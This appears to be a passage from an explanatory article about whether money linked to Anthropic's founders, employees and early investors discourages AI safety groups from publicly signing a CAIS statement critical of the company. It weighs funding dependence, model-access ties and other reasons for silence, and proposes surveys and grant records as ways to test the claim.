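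| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75 billion | The company contributed 5% of its stock |
| Other employees | Billions of dollars at the share price of early 2026 | Staff pledged shares, and Anthropic promised to match them |

These are paper values, and large holders can't sell everything at once. Most of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. But 1% of the co-founders' pledges would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what AI safety philanthropy would total over ten years at the 2024 rate.

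Two of the largest donors to AI safety had already tied the field to Anthropic by investing in the company. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic.

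Tallinn has defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other backers. His giving also grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly. He accepts that the criticism is fair and that nobody can be sure whether his investment did more good than harm. Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, which would keep him from profiting personally.

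### How dependence could work without threats

Suppose a safety group has a 50% chance of receiving $3 million from donors who made their money at Anthropic, and its director guesses that signing the statement would lower that chance to 40%. Signing then has an expected cost of $300,000, enough to pay a researcher or two for a year, and adds only one name to an already long list. A director who agrees with the whole statement could therefore decide not to sign.

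This can happen without any donor doing anything. The director's guess might be wrong, but few directors would risk $3 million to find out. If 20 groups reason the same way, all 20 stay off the list, though the donors could hardly have punished them all if they had signed together.

A group that tests Anthropic's models also needs access to them, preferably before release, and the company decides who gets it. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. Anthropic also hires many safety researchers, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has long listed safety-related jobs there. People on both sides live together and go to the same parties, which makes a public accusation more awkward.

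These ties can affect what people think, not just what they say. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose ideas influenced Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought made catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour. Someone whose views have shifted this way wouldn't tell Hendrycks in private that the statement was right, because they would no longer believe it.

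Donors can have a similar effect just by funding work they believe in. If people from Anthropic mostly support groups that share their view of the problem, those groups will grow faster than Anthropic's critics. After some years the field will be friendlier to the company, even if everybody in it says what they think.

### The argument over IPO money

Members of the effective altruism movement argued about this before Anthropic's shares began trading. One participant was shocked that most of the discussion was about how quickly donors should spend the money rather than the conflicts of interest it would create.

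The sharpest critic in the debate predicted that the new money would favour what he called Anthropic's model of AI safety. In his account, the model assumes that scientists with enough money and talent can work out how to control superintelligence within a few years, that building more capable systems helps them do so, and that technical research reduces the danger more than protest or strict regulation does. If those assumptions are wrong, the money would pay for thousands of research jobs that make the public feel safer than it is. People who think all the AI companies are reckless would struggle to get funding.

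The author he was replying to agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical research. But she thought the research was worth doing even if nobody knew whether the problem could be solved. She urged smaller donors to support lobbying and advocacy groups instead, because research charities already had plenty of money.

American tax law also encourages Anthropic employees who donate stock to fund research over political campaigns, whatever they think of regulation. Donors can usually deduct gifts of shares to a charity, but not to a group whose main work is lobbying, and charities may lobby only within limits.

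There is a little second-hand evidence of people holding back. A newcomer to the field wrote that a few people had complained that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for AI safety policies, because they were afraid of the effect on Anthropic. Hendrycks says he heard something similar. But the newcomer's account doesn't show that Open Philanthropy ever penalized anyone.

### Other reasons to agree and not sign

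A group could have told CAIS that it agreed and still had ordinary reasons for staying off the list:

- Testing organizations need companies and governments to see them as neutral. Signing a statement against one developer would make their next report on it less credible.
- Some directors may have agreed with the general point but been unable to vouch for all seven assertions. A person speaking privately can say "I agree" much more loosely than a person signing a text.
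- Anyone who hopes to persuade Anthropic to change its policies needs people there to keep listening. Hendrycks's word "relationships" could refer to this kind of influence as well as to favours.
- A group might object to the other signatories or to the organizer. As early as 2023, a critic complained that CAIS's name made it sound like the voice of a field that it hadn't built or led.
- Some people may have been polite. Telling Hendrycks that one agrees but can't sign is easier than telling him that one dislikes his statement.

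Anthropic has also given critics some reason to think they can speak safely. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". A company trying to frighten its critics would be unlikely to have its chief executive praise one of them in public. Still, a group that wants a grant may not find this very reassuring, because Amodei doesn't speak for every employee with shares to give away.

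### Testing the claim

Several signatories' organizations have taken money from Anthropic's early investors. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long donated to Soares's institute. CAIS received more than $9 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. These cases show that such money doesn't always keep people quiet. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the newer and much larger sums from Anthropic's founders and employees, most of which had yet to reach anyone when CAIS was gathering signatures.

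An anonymous survey would be a much better test. Suppose a researcher asks 40 safety groups whether they agree with the statement, and half of them rely on money linked to Anthropic. If 12 of the 20 groups in each half agree, but only two of the dependent groups signed compared with nine of the independent ones, Hendrycks is probably right that dependence keeps people silent. If only four of the dependent groups agree and three of those signed, few of them are hiding their opinions. Anthropic's donors may instead be choosing groups that already like the company, or the money may have changed the groups' minds. If the two halves agree and sign at similar rates, his claim is probably wrong.

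Hendrycks would have a strong case if grant records showed that donors stopped supporting groups soon after the groups' leaders signed, especially if similar groups that stayed silent kept their money. Former employees of the silent groups could also describe what their directors said at the time. His case would weaken if Anthropic's largest donors publicly promised not to penalize signatories and then funded some of them.

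CAIS could have collected some of this evidence itself. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" let people sign without publishing their names, and 267 had done so by 28 July. The MisAnthropic Statement has no such option. If CAIS had let groups sign anonymously and asked a trusted outsider to check who they were, the public would at least know how many groups "numerous" refers to.
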